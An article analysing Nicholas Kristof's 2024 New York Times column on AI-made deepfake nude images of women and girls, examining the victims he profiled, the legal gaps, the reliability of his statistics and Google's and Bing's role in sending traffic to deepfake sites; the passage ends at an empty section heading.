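# Nicholas Kristof's 2024 column on deepfake nude images of women and girls

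## How the column came about

*The Deepfake Porn of Kids and Celebrities That Gets Millions of Views* is an opinion column by Nicholas Kristof that the New York Times published on 23 March 2024. It covers fake sexual images and videos of real women and girls, made with AI and without their consent. Kristof told the stories of several victims and put much of the blame on Google and on Microsoft's search engine Bing for sending viewers to the sites that carry the fakes. Within days, the Salt Lake Tribune and other outlets reprinted the column under the headline *The Online Degradation of Women and Girls That We Meet With a Shrug*.

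In December 2020, Kristof wrote about abuse videos on Pornhub, and within a week Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments there. He took a similar approach in 2024, when he wanted search engines to stop directing users to deepfake sites.

### Deepfakes and nudify services

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. The name comes from a Reddit user who posted as "deepfakes" and in 2017 released a doctored sex video of a famous actress. According to the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank, the user made more, often on request, and then gave the software away.

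Those first videos were face swaps. Software laid the victim's face over a performer's in an existing film, so the body on screen was real but belonged to another woman. A nudify service, a website or app that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, needs only an ordinary snapshot, because the AI invents the body. This put more people at risk. Early deepfakes mostly put celebrities into explicit scenes, according to New Zealand's Classification Office, the state body that rates films and publications. A nudify service works just as well on a photo of a girl in the user's class. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer for victims, told The Markup for *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024) that her firm had seen deepfake cases for about five years, mostly involving celebrities, and that children were now making deepfakes of other children.

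Deepfake video sites host the fake videos of famous women and earn money from advertising and subscriptions, whereas nudify services make pictures to order. Both the videos and the pictures are forms of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which means nude or sexual images of a real person, genuine or fake, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. "Revenge porn" is the older popular name for the genuine kind, and US law in 2024 still relied heavily on the distinction between genuine and fake images.

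By then, making a fake took little skill or time. Kristof wrote that a 60-second sex video could be made in half an hour from one good picture of a face. In *Lawmakers propose anti-nonconsensual AI porn bill after Taylor Swift controversy*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Robertson (2024) noted that off-the-shelf image generators had made fakes far easier to produce, even when the generators had built-in guardrails against explicit pictures.

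The counts of deepfake videos went up too, though they aren't all comparable. The firm Deeptrace found nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96 percent of them nonconsensual pornography of women. The research company Sensity put the total at roughly 85,000 at the end of 2020. For 2023, The Markup cites an Associated Press figure of more than 143,000 new videos. The 2023 figure covers only that year's uploads, while the earlier two cover everything online at the time.

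### The law in March 2024

No federal law dealt specifically with sexual deepfakes of adults when the column appeared. The closest was a right to sue for damages over the unauthorised sharing of private intimate images, which Congress created in March 2022 and which took effect that October. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) describes it as the first federal law against such sharing. The law did not make the sharing a crime, and Congress left altered images out of the text. Three years later, the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether the 2022 right covers deepfakes. Robertson found no federal criminal statute that directly banned sharing either real or fake images of this sort.

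That left the states, and twelve days before the column, The Markup reported that 48 of them had outlawed revenge porn and ten had passed criminal laws on deepfakes, with penalties from fines to jail. New Jersey, where the schoolgirl in Kristof's opening story lives, was not among the ten. Revenge-porn laws often didn't cover deepfakes, probably because they were written for pictures of the victim's own body, and a deepfake shows someone else's body or an invented one. In Indiana, students had passed around deepfakes of a high school teacher, and state representative Sharon Negele was surprised to learn that prosecutors could not charge them under the state's revenge-porn law. Her bill to extend the law was waiting for the governor's signature that March.

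Kristof overstated the legal gap for images of minors. He wrote in the column that in the New Jersey case "there isn't a law that has been clearly broken", and two days later he told newsletter readers that this was so even when the victim is a child. On 29 March the FBI told the public, in *Child Sexual Abuse Material Created by Generative AI and Similar Online Tools* (2024), that federal law already prohibits making, sharing or possessing sexual abuse images of children, including realistic computer-generated ones. The previous November, a court had sentenced a child psychiatrist in North Carolina to 40 years in prison in a case that included his use of a web-based AI application to alter pictures of clothed minors. The FBI also listed teenagers who make fake nudes of their classmates among its examples. But the defendants in the two cases it described in detail were both adults, so those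 cases are weak evidence of what a prosecutor would do with a boy of fourteen. Kristof had better support for his point about enforcement, since the girl's mother told him that the police had said they could do nothing.

Section 230, a 1996 US provision, shields online services from most civil suits over what others post. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a court must dismiss a claim if the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the material, and someone else provided the material. Courts have applied the provision to Google, and most have held that a service keeps its protection when it sorts or promotes material with a "neutral" algorithm, one that treats the offending item like any other. A woman who found a fake video of herself near the top of a results page could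 perhaps sue the man who made it, if her state allowed that and she could find out who he was, but she had almost no case against the search engine.

The shield does not cover material that a service develops itself, so a nudify service is probably more exposed to liability than a search engine. It also does not protect against federal criminal charges or, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking. Kristof had supported the law that created the trafficking exception.

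### The earlier columns

That law grew out of a fight over Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried ads for sex. In 2017 Kristof faulted Google for opposing the bill. The technology blog Techdirt replied in *Shockingly, NY Times Columnist Is Totally Clueless About The Internet* that Google had barred Backpage from advertising with it years earlier, and that Google and many others opposed the bill because they thought it would do great damage. The 2024 column had the same elements as this earlier dispute: an abusive site, a large technology company that Kristof held partly responsible, and Section 230 as the obstacle.

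*The Children of Pornhub*, which Kristof published on 4 December 2020, reported that anyone could post to the site, which took in 6.8 million new videos a year, and that some videos showed rape, child abuse or people filmed secretly. Visitors could also download videos, so one that the site deleted could be uploaded again right away. Kristof acknowledged that most of the videos probably showed consenting adults. He proposed targeting the companies that Pornhub depended on. "I don't see why search engines, banks or credit card companies should bolster" such a business, he wrote, in a passage that Vice's *War Against Sex Workers* reproduces. The corresponding sentence in his 2024 column begins "I don't see why Google and Bing should direct traffic to" deepfake websites.

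The reaction was fast. On 8 December Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading and announced an end to downloads. On 10 December Mastercard terminated the use of its cards there, saying its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content, and Visa suspended its cards while it was still investigating, according to the Associated Press' *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020). PayPal had left the year before. On 14 December Pornhub removed everything unverified users had posted. BuzzFeed News reported that the number of videos on the site fell from 13.5 million to 2.9 million.

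Many performers who sold videos on Pornhub were furious, chiefly about the block on card payments. Only verified creators could sell there, so the block hurt people who had already proved their identity, while a man who had uploaded a rape video for free lost nothing. In the BBC's *Sex workers say 'defunding Pornhub' puts their livelihoods at risk*, one performer said she had made $34 on the site that December. Others feared that smaller platforms would be next. Performers had also been asking for years for limits on uploads and downloads, partly because pirates were reposting their work, and they resented that Kristof barely quoted them.

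Pornhub agreed to verify uploaders two days before Visa and Mastercard cut off payments, so the payment block can have added, at most, the purge of old videos. Performers had petitioned for verified uploads without success, but Pornhub agreed to them four days after Kristof wrote about the site in the Times, which shows how much influence a Times column had.

Critics also asked why he had singled out a pornography site. Pornhub pointed out that Facebook had reported 84 million instances of child sexual abuse material over three years, while the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them taken down, had reported 118 on Pornhub. The comparison is poor because Facebook was reporting on its own platform, while the foundation is an outside body that reported only what it happened to find. The foundation's chair complained in Puddephatt (2020), *Pornhub*,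 that both Pornhub's defenders and its opponents were using the figure of 118 out of context.

Melissa Gira Grant, writing in The New Republic, criticised Kristof's choice of whom to trust and whom to ignore. He had cited the Traffickinghub campaign without telling readers that it was run by Exodus Cry, a Christian group that wants to abolish the whole sex trade. He had approached Rose Kalemba, a rape survivor who organises against Pornhub, and then left her out. Grant also brought up his earlier promotion of the Somaly Mam Foundation, an anti-trafficking group that had spread allegedly invented stories of sexual slavery. She acknowledged at the start of her article that Pornhub had hosted abuse.

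Kristof returned to the subject on 16 April 2021 with "Why Do We Let Corporations Profit From Rape Videos?". In a passage quoted by National Review, he conceded that punishing one company may simply benefit its rivals, and that millions of Pornhub's customers had moved to a competitor with even fewer scruples. If viewers can always change sites, it makes some sense to look at what sends them to all of the sites, and Kristof pointed to Google. He called it "a pillar of this sleazy ecosystem", as quoted by NCOSE (2021), and estimated that about half the traffic to two large sites came from its searches. Three years later he wrote that search engines "are pillars of that sleazy and exploitative ecosystem".

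The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) is a campaign group that began in the 1960s as Morality in Media and opposes pornography in general. Within a week of the 2021 column, NCOSE and 104 survivors and advocates from 13 countries had sent a letter to Google's chief executive. When NCOSE announced the letter, it contrasted Google's careful handling of searches about suicide with its results for abusive pornography. Kristof made the same comparison in 2024.

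### From autumn 2023 to publication

On 25 March 2024, Kristof described how the deepfake column began in a Times newsletter headed *Why do we let tech companies profit off nude deepfakes?* (2024). He had learned the scale of the problem the previous autumn from Breeze Liu, a young executive, and then worked on the column for months. Others had made deepfakes from a nude video of Liu that was filmed secretly and first appeared on Pornhub, a subject of his earlier work. Several things surprised him in the reporting, including the power of the technology and the "recklessness" of the search engines. He was most surprised that society seemed to expect women and schoolgirls to put up with the deepfakes.

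On this account, he was already at work when the subject became front-page news. On 24 January 2024, users of X, formerly Twitter, began spreading AI-made sexual images showing the singer Taylor Swift at a football game. *Taylor Swift and the Dangers of Deepfake Pornography*, a blog post by the US National Sexual Violence Resource Center (NSVRC), puts the views at over 45 million in 17 hours. The Markup gives 47 million for a single image; the two figures probably describe the same post. The White House press secretary called on Congress to legislate, and within a week senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue.

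Good Morning America reported on a later fake, a video of the podcaster Bobbi Althoff, and observed that anyone could see the Swift pictures were fabricated, but the Althoff video was almost indistinguishable from real footage. Posts promoting it received more than 6.5 million views.

It was also an election year, and much of the public worry about deepfakes was about their effect on voters. Kristof began with two examples, a robocall that imitated President Biden and a fake video of Swift endorsing Donald Trump, but said that sexual deepfakes were "a far bigger problem". By volume he was right. The Classification Office cites research in which 90 to 95 percent of the deepfake videos online at the end of 2020 were nonconsensual pornography, and puts the share that target politicians at 5 percent. Kristof gave the sexual images of Swift one sentence, then turned to the case of a fourteen-year-old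 in New Jersey.

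## The victims and the figures in the column

### The people in the column

Francesca Mani was in class in October 2023 when she was called over the loudspeaker to the office of her New Jersey high school. An assistant principal and a counsellor told her that one or more male classmates had used a nudify service on a photo of her, and that boys had done the same to other girls in her year. In the hallway she passed girls crying over the same news and a group of boys mocking them. Her family went to the police and lawyers but found no remedy. Mani, then 14, started a website and began meeting state legislators and members of Congress, and later campaigned for the Take It Down Act. Kristof used her case to show that any schoolgirl can become a victim and that the adults around her may be unable to help.

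Kristof also wrote about a member of Congress, without naming her. One deepfake video site displayed her official portrait along with 28 fake sex videos of her, and another had 90. He saw this as showing that the burden of deepfakes falls disproportionately on prominent women. In 2024 he had little evidence beyond individual examples. According to an article for EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, the American Sunlight Project was the first to measure how often members of Congress appear on such sites.

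Noelle Martin, from Perth, Australia, was 17 when someone doctored an image of her into pornography. She became a lawyer and lobbied for tighter rules, and people retaliated with more fakes, some including her underage sister. Kristof thought her lobbying might be part of the reason Australia seemed ahead of other countries in regulating deepfakes. Martin told him the abuse was "potentially permanent" and could damage a victim's education, work and relationships for life.

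Kristof acknowledged that deepfakes occasionally target boys, often for "sextortion", in which a predator threatens to spread images unless the victim pays or sends nudes. His example is a 14-year-old who told the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US nonprofit, that the fakes looked "SCARY real", and had given the predator debit card details. Kristof did not say whether the child was a boy, though most readers will assume so because the example follows a passage about boys.

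### Breeze Liu and the 832 links

Liu's story has changed considerably as it has been retold. In the column, it begins in 2020, when a friend calls to tell her that the secretly filmed video is on Pornhub. Others downloaded it and posted it elsewhere, and the material ended up on at least 832 links. Liu came close to suicide. She then founded Alecto AI, a start-up that helps victims find images of themselves and get them taken down, although its pilot app could search only a limited set of data. The police had been no more helpful to her than to the Mani family. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese-American victim of deepfake porn attack by man she spurned*, officers in Berkeley, California, told her they could do nothing and asked whether she had engaged in prostitution.

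It is unclear how much of this material was fake. Kristof wrote only that people had "apparently" used the video to make deepfakes. In February 2025 WIRED reported that a French hotline had found 395 nonconsensual images behind the 832 links and judged none of them likely to be AI-made. Some fakes may have disappeared before the hotline looked, and it may have misjudged a few images. Still, its review is the best available evidence, and it suggests the images were genuine.

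Other outlets were less careful than Kristof. Two weeks after the column, The Bend Bulletin reported in *How one deepfake revenge porn victim is changing the system* (2024) that the single video had "spawned hundreds of deepfake iterations". The Masters of Scale podcast episode *How to use AI to fight online image abuse* refers to more than 800 AI-made videos, apparently because someone mistook each link for a separate fake. In the People magazine profile *My Only Choice Is Changing the Internet*, Dodd (2024) described even the first video as a doctored clip.

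Much of what Kristof wanted to show with Liu's case doesn't depend on AI, since a search engine can lead people to a secret recording as easily as to a fake. But the case is weak evidence about deepfakes. Martin's case has a similar problem, because Kristof did not say that whoever first doctored her picture had used AI.

Liu's later dispute with Microsoft was over hosting, which the column did not cover. Kristof wrote about Microsoft as the owner of Bing, and a Microsoft spokeswoman pointed him to a web form for victims who want links removed from the search results. Removing a link from search leaves the page online, and some of the material was on Microsoft's servers. The Bend Bulletin reported that 142 items showing Liu were still live on Azure, the company's cloud service, in April 2024. Liu said Microsoft's abuse team had not responded to requests to delete them; Microsoft said it was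 investigating. "But when you are an activist, now they suddenly want to investigate," she said. According to WIRED, about 140 links stayed on Microsoft's servers until the middle of that year.

### Where the 98 percent came from

Near the top of the column, Kristof cited "one recent study" as finding that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99 percent of the people they targeted were women or girls. His link leads to a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes (now Security Hero), which Euronews (2023) described as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. Kristof also used the report's finding that 74 percent of viewers felt no guilt. The report seems to be his source for saying that a one-minute sex video takes half an hour to make, though it gives the time as under 25 minutes. Academic work offered few alternatives. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024),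 a paper on a UK survey, found little primary research on how often the public sees deepfakes, and it too relied on Home Security Heroes for several figures.

The pornographic share that Home Security Heroes reported depends heavily on its choice of sample. It analysed 95,820 videos which, according to The Star's *Rising tide of deepfake pornography targets K-pop stars* (2024), came from the top ten deepfake pornography sites and from 85 deepfake channels on platforms such as YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. Everything on the ten sites was pornographic by definition. If the 2 percent that were not pornographic all came from the channels, that makes about 1,900 videos, or 23 per channel. If the researchers had included ten times as many channels of the same size, the pornographic share would have fallen to 83 percent.

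Deeptrace's 2019 figure of 96 percent has the same weakness, but Deeptrace published its method. In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 videos: 13,254 on dedicated deepfake pornography sites, 802 on mainstream pornography sites and just over 600 elsewhere. Searching YouTube brought up too many videos that were only about deepfakes, so they looked instead at channels that published mostly or only deepfakes, and would have missed a political fake on an ordinary account.

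Home Security Heroes probably missed a lot of pornography too. It presented its 95,820 videos as the total online, but Sjouwerman (2023), in *Exponential Deepfake Porn is Out of Control And a Huge Security Risk*, cites a study that found 244,625 uploads to popular deepfake video sites over seven years, 113,000 of them in the first nine months of 2023. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) found about 43,000 videos, showing 3,800 people, on one large site. With gaps in both counts, the true pornographic share could be above or below 98 percent. Most deepfake videos in 2023 were still very likely pornographic. For other deepfakes to equal even Home Security Heroes' low count of pornographic ones, there would have to have been about 50 times as many as it found.

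Sexual content makes up a smaller share of the deepfakes ordinary people see than of the videos counted online. *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* (Jacques, 2025) describes a police-commissioned survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, 67 percent of whom had seen a deepfake or thought they might have. According to CARE's *One in four unconcerned about non consensual sexual deepfakes* (2025), many of these deepfakes were humorous or political, while 21 percent were sexual and 14 percent were sexual content involving someone the respondent knew. These results are compatible with the counts of videos because most deepfake pornography sits on specialised sites that many people never open, but "98 percent of deepfakes" is a poor description of what the public sees.

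The figure is nonetheless often repeated as fact. In May 2024 The Regulatory Review's *Is AI-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence the Next Pandemic?* attributed both percentages to "one study", in nearly the same words as Kristof. In January 2026 two members of the Northern Ireland Assembly quoted the 98 percent in a debate, and one of them said the company had "assessed all deepfake videos online". A third member cited the 2019 figure of 96 percent, which also appears in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review with contributions from academics around the world. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* found the politicians' claims "supported by evidence" but did not examine how the choice of websites affected the result. FactCheckNI also looked for more recent research but found no newer count of videos.

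### Women, girls and men

The 99 percent figure describes only the people who appear on deepfake video sites. South Korean singers and actresses made up 53 percent of them, and the ten most frequent targets were all singers or actresses, according to The Korea Times' *South Korea most targeted by deepfake crimes worldwide* (2024). Ajder and colleagues had earlier found only women on five such sites, whereas 61 percent of the people in deepfakes on YouTube channels were men. Vice reported that they compared 7,144 videos from the sites with fewer than 500 from the channels. The researchers determined gender by looking up names from the video titles in Wikidata, an open database, which works for well-known people. Neither company's count would have included a fake photo that boys passed around a school.

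Kristof cited a British study in which 99.6 percent of AI-made sexual images of children were of girls. The figure comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). IWF analysts examined a single dark-web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI images in September 2023. They assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,562 to be realistic criminal images of children. The 99.6 percent applies to those 2,562. The IWF warned that this forum's users generally preferred images of girls, that the same few people had made large batches of the images, and that results might differ on a forum where users preferred images of boys.

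Kristof mentioned none of these limits. He also put the figure in a paragraph about nudify services, although the IWF was writing mainly about software that makes pictures, sometimes of children who do not exist, from typed descriptions. The same paragraph included the more relevant fact that some nudify services cannot produce a naked male.

Surveys that ask people about their own experience give less lopsided results. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, which covers more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent of respondents said that someone had made such images of them, and men said so more often than women. In a later survey of over 7,000 people, described in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 56 percent of those who had shared sexual deepfakes reported sharing images of men and 41 percent reported sharing images of women.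 For nonconsensual intimate imagery more broadly, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) lists some studies with higher rates for men, some with higher rates for women and some with little difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the ten-country survey's 2.2 percent figure but concludes that this kind of imagery "overwhelmingly targets women and girls". The conflict may come partly from what each method can detect, since people can report only the images they know about, and many women on deepfake video sites probably never find out. A survey also gives a crude joke between friends the same weight as 90 videos of one politician. And 2.2 percent of 16,000 is only about 350 people, which is not many to split by sex and country. The 99 percent figure fairly describes the video sites but is probably too high for victims as a whole.

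A survey of teenagers is more informative about girls like Mani than any percentage of videos. In March 2025 the child-safety nonprofit Thorn reported that 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. *Synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, Indicator's guide to the research, estimates that this is about a million teenagers.

### The men the column left out

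A response in Ms. Magazine praised the column but objected that Kristof focused on the victims and left out the people who harm them. The writer correctly counted nine mentions of girls, seven of women and none of men. But Kristof did report that Mani's male classmates made the pictures and that boys at her school laughed at the girls in the hallway.

The objection is stronger for adults, whom Kristof called "users" or "pornographers". The best example is a figure that the Ms. writer quoted without noticing the problem. Kristof wrote that 74 percent of "deepfake pornography users" reported no guilt, apparently citing a Home Security Heroes survey of American men, 48 percent of whom had seen such material at least once. In the later survey that PsyPost described, 29 percent of men had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, compared with 8 percent of women, which supports the Ms. writer's assumption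 about the audience.

Kristof took the 74 percent as a sign of a blasé attitude towards victims. It is weak evidence of society's attitude, since people who watch these videos are presumably less bothered by them than everyone else. In the survey from England and Wales, about one person in four was unconcerned about nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Jacques reported that those who found them acceptable were more likely to be men under 45 and to watch pornography.

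### 24 million visitors

Kristof reported that 34 nudify services had a combined 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. This matches his source, *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for the analytics company Graphika that used data from the traffic firm Similarweb. The number of people may be lower, because someone who visited five of the sites that month would count five times if the total is a simple sum of each site's visitors. Lakatos mentions no correction for this.

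Such overlap was probably common. Many services gave away a few pictures before charging, so users who ran out of free ones had a reason to try another site. Someone who visited the same site on a phone and a laptop could also be counted twice. The number of people was probably well below 24 million, though the published data don't show by how much. Murphy (2023) had already described the visitors as "24 million people" in *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*, a Bloomberg report on the finding. Some visitors may have looked without making a picture. However, the total covers only websites, and Lakatos also found at least a million users in 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services.

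More recent figures count visits rather than visitors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a counter-extremism organisation, found 21 million visits a month to 31 sites, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading services in October 2025, 4 percent more than six months earlier. Because one person can make several visits, the 31 sites had at most 21 million visitors a month. That doesn't show that the audience has shrunk since 2023, because the researchers tracked different sets of sites.

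Lakatos was mostly interested in how the services found their customers. He counted over 32,100 posts and comments on Reddit and X with referral links to the services in the first nine months of 2023, compared with 1,280 in all of 2022. Most of the promotion he saw was meant to draw people from mainstream social media to the services' own sites, Telegram groups or apps. Kristof used the visitor total but concentrated on search engines and didn't mention this marketing.

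## The charge that Google and Bing send users to deepfake sites

Deepfake video sites sell advertising and subscriptions, so they need a steady supply of visitors. Kristof called Google "essential to the business model" because it sends them there. He also thought Google could stop doing so. It already shows a suicide helpline as the first result when people ask how to kill themselves, and gives little useful help to people who ask how to poison a spouse. Google was "socially responsible when it wants to be", he wrote, but seemed indifferent to the women and girls in the fakes.

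Google intervenes when people search for suicide methods, even though that is what they are looking for. This undercuts the most natural defence of a search engine, which is that it only shows people what they ask for. Google came close to that defence in January 2024. According to PetaPixel's *Google and Bing Put AI Deepfake Porn at Top* (2024), it told NBC News that it designs its rankings to avoid shocking people with explicit content "that they aren't looking for".

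The two cases differ because a suicidal person is in danger and may accept help, whereas a man searching for deepfakes is harming someone else and has no use for a helpline. Google's *Improving Search to better protect people from harassment* describes a closer precedent. Once someone had asked Google to remove a page on a site with "predatory practices", Google automatically lowered similar sites in searches for people's names. It based the change on what it already did for victims of revenge porn. NCOSE, which calls these "slander sites", dates the change to 2021. So by then Google was adjusting its rankings to protect people other than the searcher, including women in real intimate images, yet it didn't announce the same protections for fakes until July 2024. That delay supports Kristof's charge better than the suicide example does.

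### The search test

Kristof's own evidence came from a single search. Seven of Google's top ten video results were explicit sex videos involving famous women, compared with all ten of Bing's and none of Yahoo's. He didn't give the search terms, and it matters a great deal whether he typed only an actress's name or asked for fakes of her. He also didn't say whether he had turned off safe search, which hides explicit results, or whether all the videos were fakes.

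NBC News had run a larger test ten weeks earlier. It searched Google and Bing for 36 famous women, adding a word for such fakes to each name, with safe search off. NBC Washington reported that deepfake images or links to deepfake videos were among the top results for 34 of the names on Google and 35 on Bing. More than half of the top results led to one popular site or a competitor. On this evidence the two search engines were about equally bad, and the gap between seven and ten in Kristof's test probably means little. Because NBC searched specifically for fakes, its test shows how easily people looking for them could find them, but not how often others came across them by accident.

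Yahoo's results were clean in Kristof's test, even though Yahoo has long bought most of its search results from Microsoft, under an agreement dating from 2009. If Bing also supplied Yahoo's video results that day, Yahoo had access to the same pages and something filtered them out. That would support Kristof's claim that the results were a choice. But the filter may have been just a stricter default safe search setting, which Bing's users could also have turned on.

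### How much traffic came from search

Kristof did not say how much traffic search engines sent to these sites, but Bloomberg had published several figures the previous August, using Similarweb data. Senator Dick Durbin, then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later repeated them in a letter to Google's chief executive (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Search engines sent 25.2 million visits to the five most popular deepfake sites in July 2023. Traffic to the top 20 sites rose by 285 percent over the three years to that month, and Google was its largest single source. Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves Deepfake Porn Sites Lower in Its Search Rankings* (2024) puts Google's share at almost half in mid-2023.

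MrDeepFakes, the largest of the sites, depended even more on search engines. Indicator's *Faked Up 12* reported that the site got 60 percent of its traffic from unpaid search results in June 2024.

These shares probably overstate how many viewers the sites would have lost without search. If a man already knows a site and types its name into Google instead of its address, his visit counts as coming from search, though he would most likely have reached the site anyway. Similarweb's totals don't separate him from someone who discovered the site by searching for an actress. Still, Kristof was right that a business that gets half its visits through one company depends heavily on that company's decisions.

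His charge fits nudify services less well. In 2024, Indicator found that roughly 1 million of one leading service's 4.4 million monthly visits came from search. Most came some other way, as one would expect given the social media marketing that Lakatos had documented. The schoolgirl at the start of the column was the victim of a nudify service, but the remedy Kristof pressed hardest would have done more for the actresses and politicians on the video sites.

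Google also knew which sites people were complaining about. Twelve days before the column, WIRED reported that the company had received more than 13,000 copyright complaints about a dozen of the most popular deepfake sites, covering almost 30,000 links. Google had removed over 11,000 links to one site but still listed the rest of it. Many of the women who complained were gamers and streamers, according to NCOSE. Copyright law helps them because they often own the footage used in a deepfake, but it does little for a woman whose picture someone else took. NCOSE had been asking Google since 2021 to drop such sites from its results entirely.

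### The replies and the first changes

No Google official would discuss the problem with Kristof on the record. Cathy Edwards, a vice president for search, sent a statement that the company was "actively developing additional safeguards" and pointed to its process for removing material from search. Microsoft's spokeswoman mentioned its own removal form, encouraged users to adjust their safe-search settings and acknowledged that "more work needs to be done." Safe search is a weak answer to Kristof's complaint. It spares people who don't want to see explicit videos, but the women in those videos can't stop others from turning it off.

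On 1 April the Times printed letters about the column from seven readers (Poley, Betz and colleagues, 2024), including a call for collective pressure on Google and Microsoft to remove deepfake content from their search results. By early May Google had banned advertisements for services that make deepfake pornography. According to Durbin's letter, which cites NCOSE, Google had also removed at least three nudify apps from its app store, and YouTube had taken down 120 videos associated with such apps.

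Then, on 14 May, Bloomberg reported that Google was lowering deepfake video sites in its search rankings. People could still find the sites. Some victims' advocates called the change too little too late, according to The Star's *Google moves deepfake porn sites lower in its search rankings* (2024).

The early figures looked encouraging. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lowers Search Rankings Of Deepfake Porn Sites* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's figures for US desktop traffic from all search engines. In the first ten days of May, search traffic to MrDeepFakes was 21 percent below its average for the previous six months, and traffic to the second-largest site was down 25 percent. Search Engine Roundtable also checked another provider's data, which showed an 11 percent drop in MrDeepFakes' visibility on Google between April and May.

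Ten days is a short period, though, and the six-month average included January, when the fake images of Taylor Swift were in the news and curiosity about deepfakes was presumably high. Some of the fall may reflect interest returning to normal. If about 60 percent of the site's visits came from search, a 21 percent fall in those visits would reduce its total traffic by only about an eighth.

Durbin wrote to Google's chief executive on 17 June. He welcomed the demotion but objected that people could still find the sites through Google. He wrote that the company "cannot simply place the onus on harmed individuals to police this material". He asked eight questions, including how long Google takes to remove a link after a victim asks, and wanted answers by 28 June.

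### What Google refused and what it adopted

In July, WIRED reported that Google had turned down many more proposals for fighting deepfake abuse than it had accepted. The most important one it rejected was to use StopNCII, a system launched in 2021 that lets victims flag intimate images so that participating companies can detect copies. Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Pornhub already used it. *Big Tech May (Finally) Be Taking Explicit Deepfakes Seriously* (Williams, 2024) reports that former Google employees told WIRED their superiors had repeatedly refused to adopt the system.

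Paresh Dave, a reporter at WIRED, explained the refusals in an interview with Sy, Corkery and Vela, in *Nonconsensual sexual images posted online made worse by deepfakes and AI technology*. Survivors, their advocates and Google's own staff had proposed ways to reduce the burden on victims, but Google worried about censoring too much and looking like a regulator of the internet. The worry about censorship has some basis, since a search engine that removes anything a complainant calls nonconsensual will sometimes remove lawful material. But it is a poor reason to reject StopNCII, which matches copies of specific images that someone has already reported.

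Google announced its largest set of changes on 31 July. Higham (2024) explained them in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*. When a victim gets a fake removed from search, Google also tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about her, and looks for duplicates of the image to remove. When someone searches for fakes of a named person, Google tries to put news articles and other non-explicit pages first. It also lowers the ranking of every page on a site that has had many removals. Higham acknowledged that Google's systems had trouble telling deepfakes of an actor from the actor's real nude scenes.

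Google said in the announcement that the year's updates had reduced exposure to explicit image results on such searches by over 70 percent. It gave no method or starting level, so outsiders can't check the figure. The figure covers only image results on searches for fakes of a named person, whereas Kristof had counted videos. Williams tried some searches a few days later and found that the changes seemed to work for the most famous women, but deepfake videos of less well-known influencers still appeared within the first three pages of results.

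The gap between stars and influencers may come from the design of Google's system. Google was not scanning for new deepfakes and would remove one only after a victim had successfully flagged it, according to NBC Connecticut's *Google announces steps to combat nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes*. Demotion of a whole site depends on the same reports, and a woman can't report a fake she doesn't know about.

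Google gave its fullest defence that October, in a letter to thirteen senators from its vice president for government affairs (Isakowitz 2024). A victim could now list several links on one form, or report a picture directly from the image results. Google also computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each image it removes, and deletes matching copies. Isakowitz wrote that this catches the "vast majority" of duplicates, but that people can get past it by altering a picture slightly. Hashing has a bigger limitation with deepfakes, because it finds only copies of a known image, and someone with the right software can make a new fake of the same woman, with a new hash, in minutes.

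Isakowitz also said that people can still reach a page through social media or another search engine after its removal from search, so victims need the host to delete it as well. This is search engines' most common defence, and Liu's experience with Microsoft's servers showed that he is right. But Kristof's complaint was about the audience that Google supplied, and Google could reduce that audience without the host's help.

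### How much the column had to do with it

Durbin's letter is the clearest effect of the column. He cited the column, under its first headline, for the misogyny of the forums where people trade deepfakes. One of his questions also seems to come from it. He quoted "a Google executive" on the additional safeguards under development, without giving a source, and asked what they were and when they would arrive. The words are from the statement Edwards sent to Kristof, and Durbin's ellipsis falls where Kristof had interrupted the quotation. Google's January statement to NBC began almost identically but continued differently, and no other outlet appears to have printed the version Durbin used.

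Google's changes are much harder to credit to Kristof. In that January statement, made ten weeks before the column and quoted by PetaPixel, the company said it was working on wider protections, chiefly so that known victims would no longer have to request each removal separately. It announced essentially the same thing in July. According to Isakowitz, a clarification of how Google handles sites with a high proportion of nonconsensual imagery came in December 2023. By then, victims and advocates had been lobbying for some time, and academics had joined them, including the law professor McGlynn in *Deepfake Nudes and Why Google Must Act* (2023). Bloomberg credited the May demotion to months of such lobbying.

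The column may have indirectly sped up Google's work, but it probably didn't change its direction. NBC Connecticut linked the July announcement to pressure from lawmakers and named Durbin's letter, which drew on the column. But Durbin relied more on Bloomberg, NBC and WIRED than on Kristof, and Google could hardly have designed and tested the new systems in the six weeks after the letter.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

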